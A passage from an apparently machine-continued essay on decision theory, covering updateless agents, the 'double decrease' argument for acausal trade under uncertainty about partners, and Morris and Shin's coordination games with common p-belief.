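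Updateless agents choose their policies this way. Suppose A's policy is to cooperate whenever it knows that the share is one half, and B's is to cooperate whenever it has received at least one message. When the share is one half, A gets no reply 19 per cent of the time and then loses 0.29 on average, but it gains 0.5 the other 81 per cent of the time. Overall, A averages a gain of 0.35 and B a gain of 0.6, so both do better than if they always defected. Two updateless agents could therefore cooperate where agents that decide message by message could not. But each must still be confident that the other is updateless too and will keep to its policy when it hears nothing.

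### Partners that may not exist

In acausal trade, agents that cannot communicate or influence each other cooperate because each expects the other to reason similarly. According to the "double decrease" argument, uncertainty about whether partners exist reduces such trade twice.

In the simplest version, each of two agents can give the other any amount of benefit. The first small amount costs almost nothing and each further amount costs more, so that giving g costs g²/2 in total. If both agents certainly exist, each gives 1 at a cost of 1/2 and gains 1/2. Now suppose each thinks that the other exists with probability q. It keeps giving until the cost of a little more equals q, the chance that somebody on the other side is doing the same. Each then gives q at a cost of q²/2 and receives q with probability q. The expected gain is

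q × q − q²/2 = q²/2.

If q is one half, the gain falls to a quarter of its full value, because a partner is half as likely and any partner gives half as much.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, conditional cooperators cooperate fully until f falls to 1/3 and then stop, because they can't cooperate a little less in response to doubt. The table shows the gain as a percentage of what it would be without doubt.

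| Probability of a suitable partner | Gifts of any size | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 81 | 85 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.3 | 9 | 0 |

The second decrease therefore occurs only if partners can adjust how much they give. It also depends on uncertainty about who exists, not just on the number of partners. If the agents know exactly who exists, and benefiting several others together requires no less sacrifice than benefiting them separately, each agent gains 1/2 from every partner, so losing one of two known partners only halves the gain.

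Each agent knows that the other is giving less, but this doesn't cause a third decrease or any later ones, because both agents know q, know that the other knows it, and so on. How much an agent gives depends on the chance that the other matches a small increase, and the amount the other already gives doesn't affect this chance. Suppose that a partner who exists also has only a probability r of having thought of the trade. Those who have thought of it are all in the same position, like the agents who have seen the census. Each gives qr and gains (qr)²/2. With q and r both at 0.8, the gain falls from 0.32 to about 0.2 and no further.

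Doubts do compound without limit when agents try to match each other exactly. In another of Morris and Shin's examples, two friends want to meet on a long street, at the bar at one end if it is dry and at the restaurant at the other end if it is wet. One can see the weather, and the other has a forecast that is wrong 10 per cent of the time. Each may stand anywhere on the street and wants above all to be close to the other.

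Each friend's best spot is a weighted average of the other's two spots, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The distance between each friend's dry-weather and wet-weather spots is therefore 0.8 times the distance between the other's. Each distance then equals 0.64 times itself, so both must be zero. The friends end up at the same spot whatever the weather, even though the weather is common 0.9-belief when the forecast is right. The result is the same however small the chance of a wrong forecast.

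Trading partners would face this problem if each tried to give exactly what it expected to receive and their evidence about the value of the trade differed slightly. Their gifts would then not depend on that evidence at all. The double decrease argument avoids the problem by assuming that both know the same q.

### Making cooperation possible and choosing it

Cooperation doesn't require common knowledge of decision procedures. In the census example, no agent learns which procedure the other runs, and common 0.8-belief about the population is enough. Morris and Shin generalize this result to games with finitely many players and choices. If each player's act is strictly better than any alternative when the payoffs are common knowledge and the others do their part, the same acts remain best with common p-belief in the payoffs, for some p below 1. Some well-known results need even less. *Epistemic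 Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* proves, without assuming common knowledge, that two players' expectations of each other form a Nash equilibrium if both know the payoffs, know that both are rational, and know what each expects the other to do.

Common knowledge isn't sufficient for cooperation either. If it is common knowledge that only a fifth of agents are conditional cooperators, all agents defect. Even if the commonly known share is one half, universal defection is still an equilibrium, because when each conditional cooperator expects the others to defect, r is 0 and defecting is the right response. Similarly, when Morris and Shin's generals have common knowledge that the enemy is unprepared, it is an equilibrium for both to attack and also for neither to attack.

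The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same difficulty for a couple, Robert and Liz, who have lost each other in a department store. Robert should go to the second floor only if he is confident enough that Liz will go there. She will go there only if she is confident enough that he will, so he needs confidence in her confidence, and so on. Common knowledge that both will choose the second floor would be enough, but no amount of knowledge about the store or each other's rationality implies that they will choose it.

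Common knowledge of the agents' decision procedures can lead to cooperation only if those procedures select it. Suppose two agents each check whether cooperation among all informed conditional cooperators would be consistent and better for each of them than defection, and cooperate if so. If they have common knowledge that they both use this procedure, they both cooperate. Now suppose two agents with the same payoffs and the same census each start by expecting defection, and change that forecast only if defecting stops being the best response to it. They both defect, even with common knowledge that they both use this procedure.

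Exact copies that follow EDT or FDT, and know that they are copies, cooperate anyway. Agents that are merely similar may still disagree over the unequal bargains that Nesov described, even when their procedures are common knowledge.
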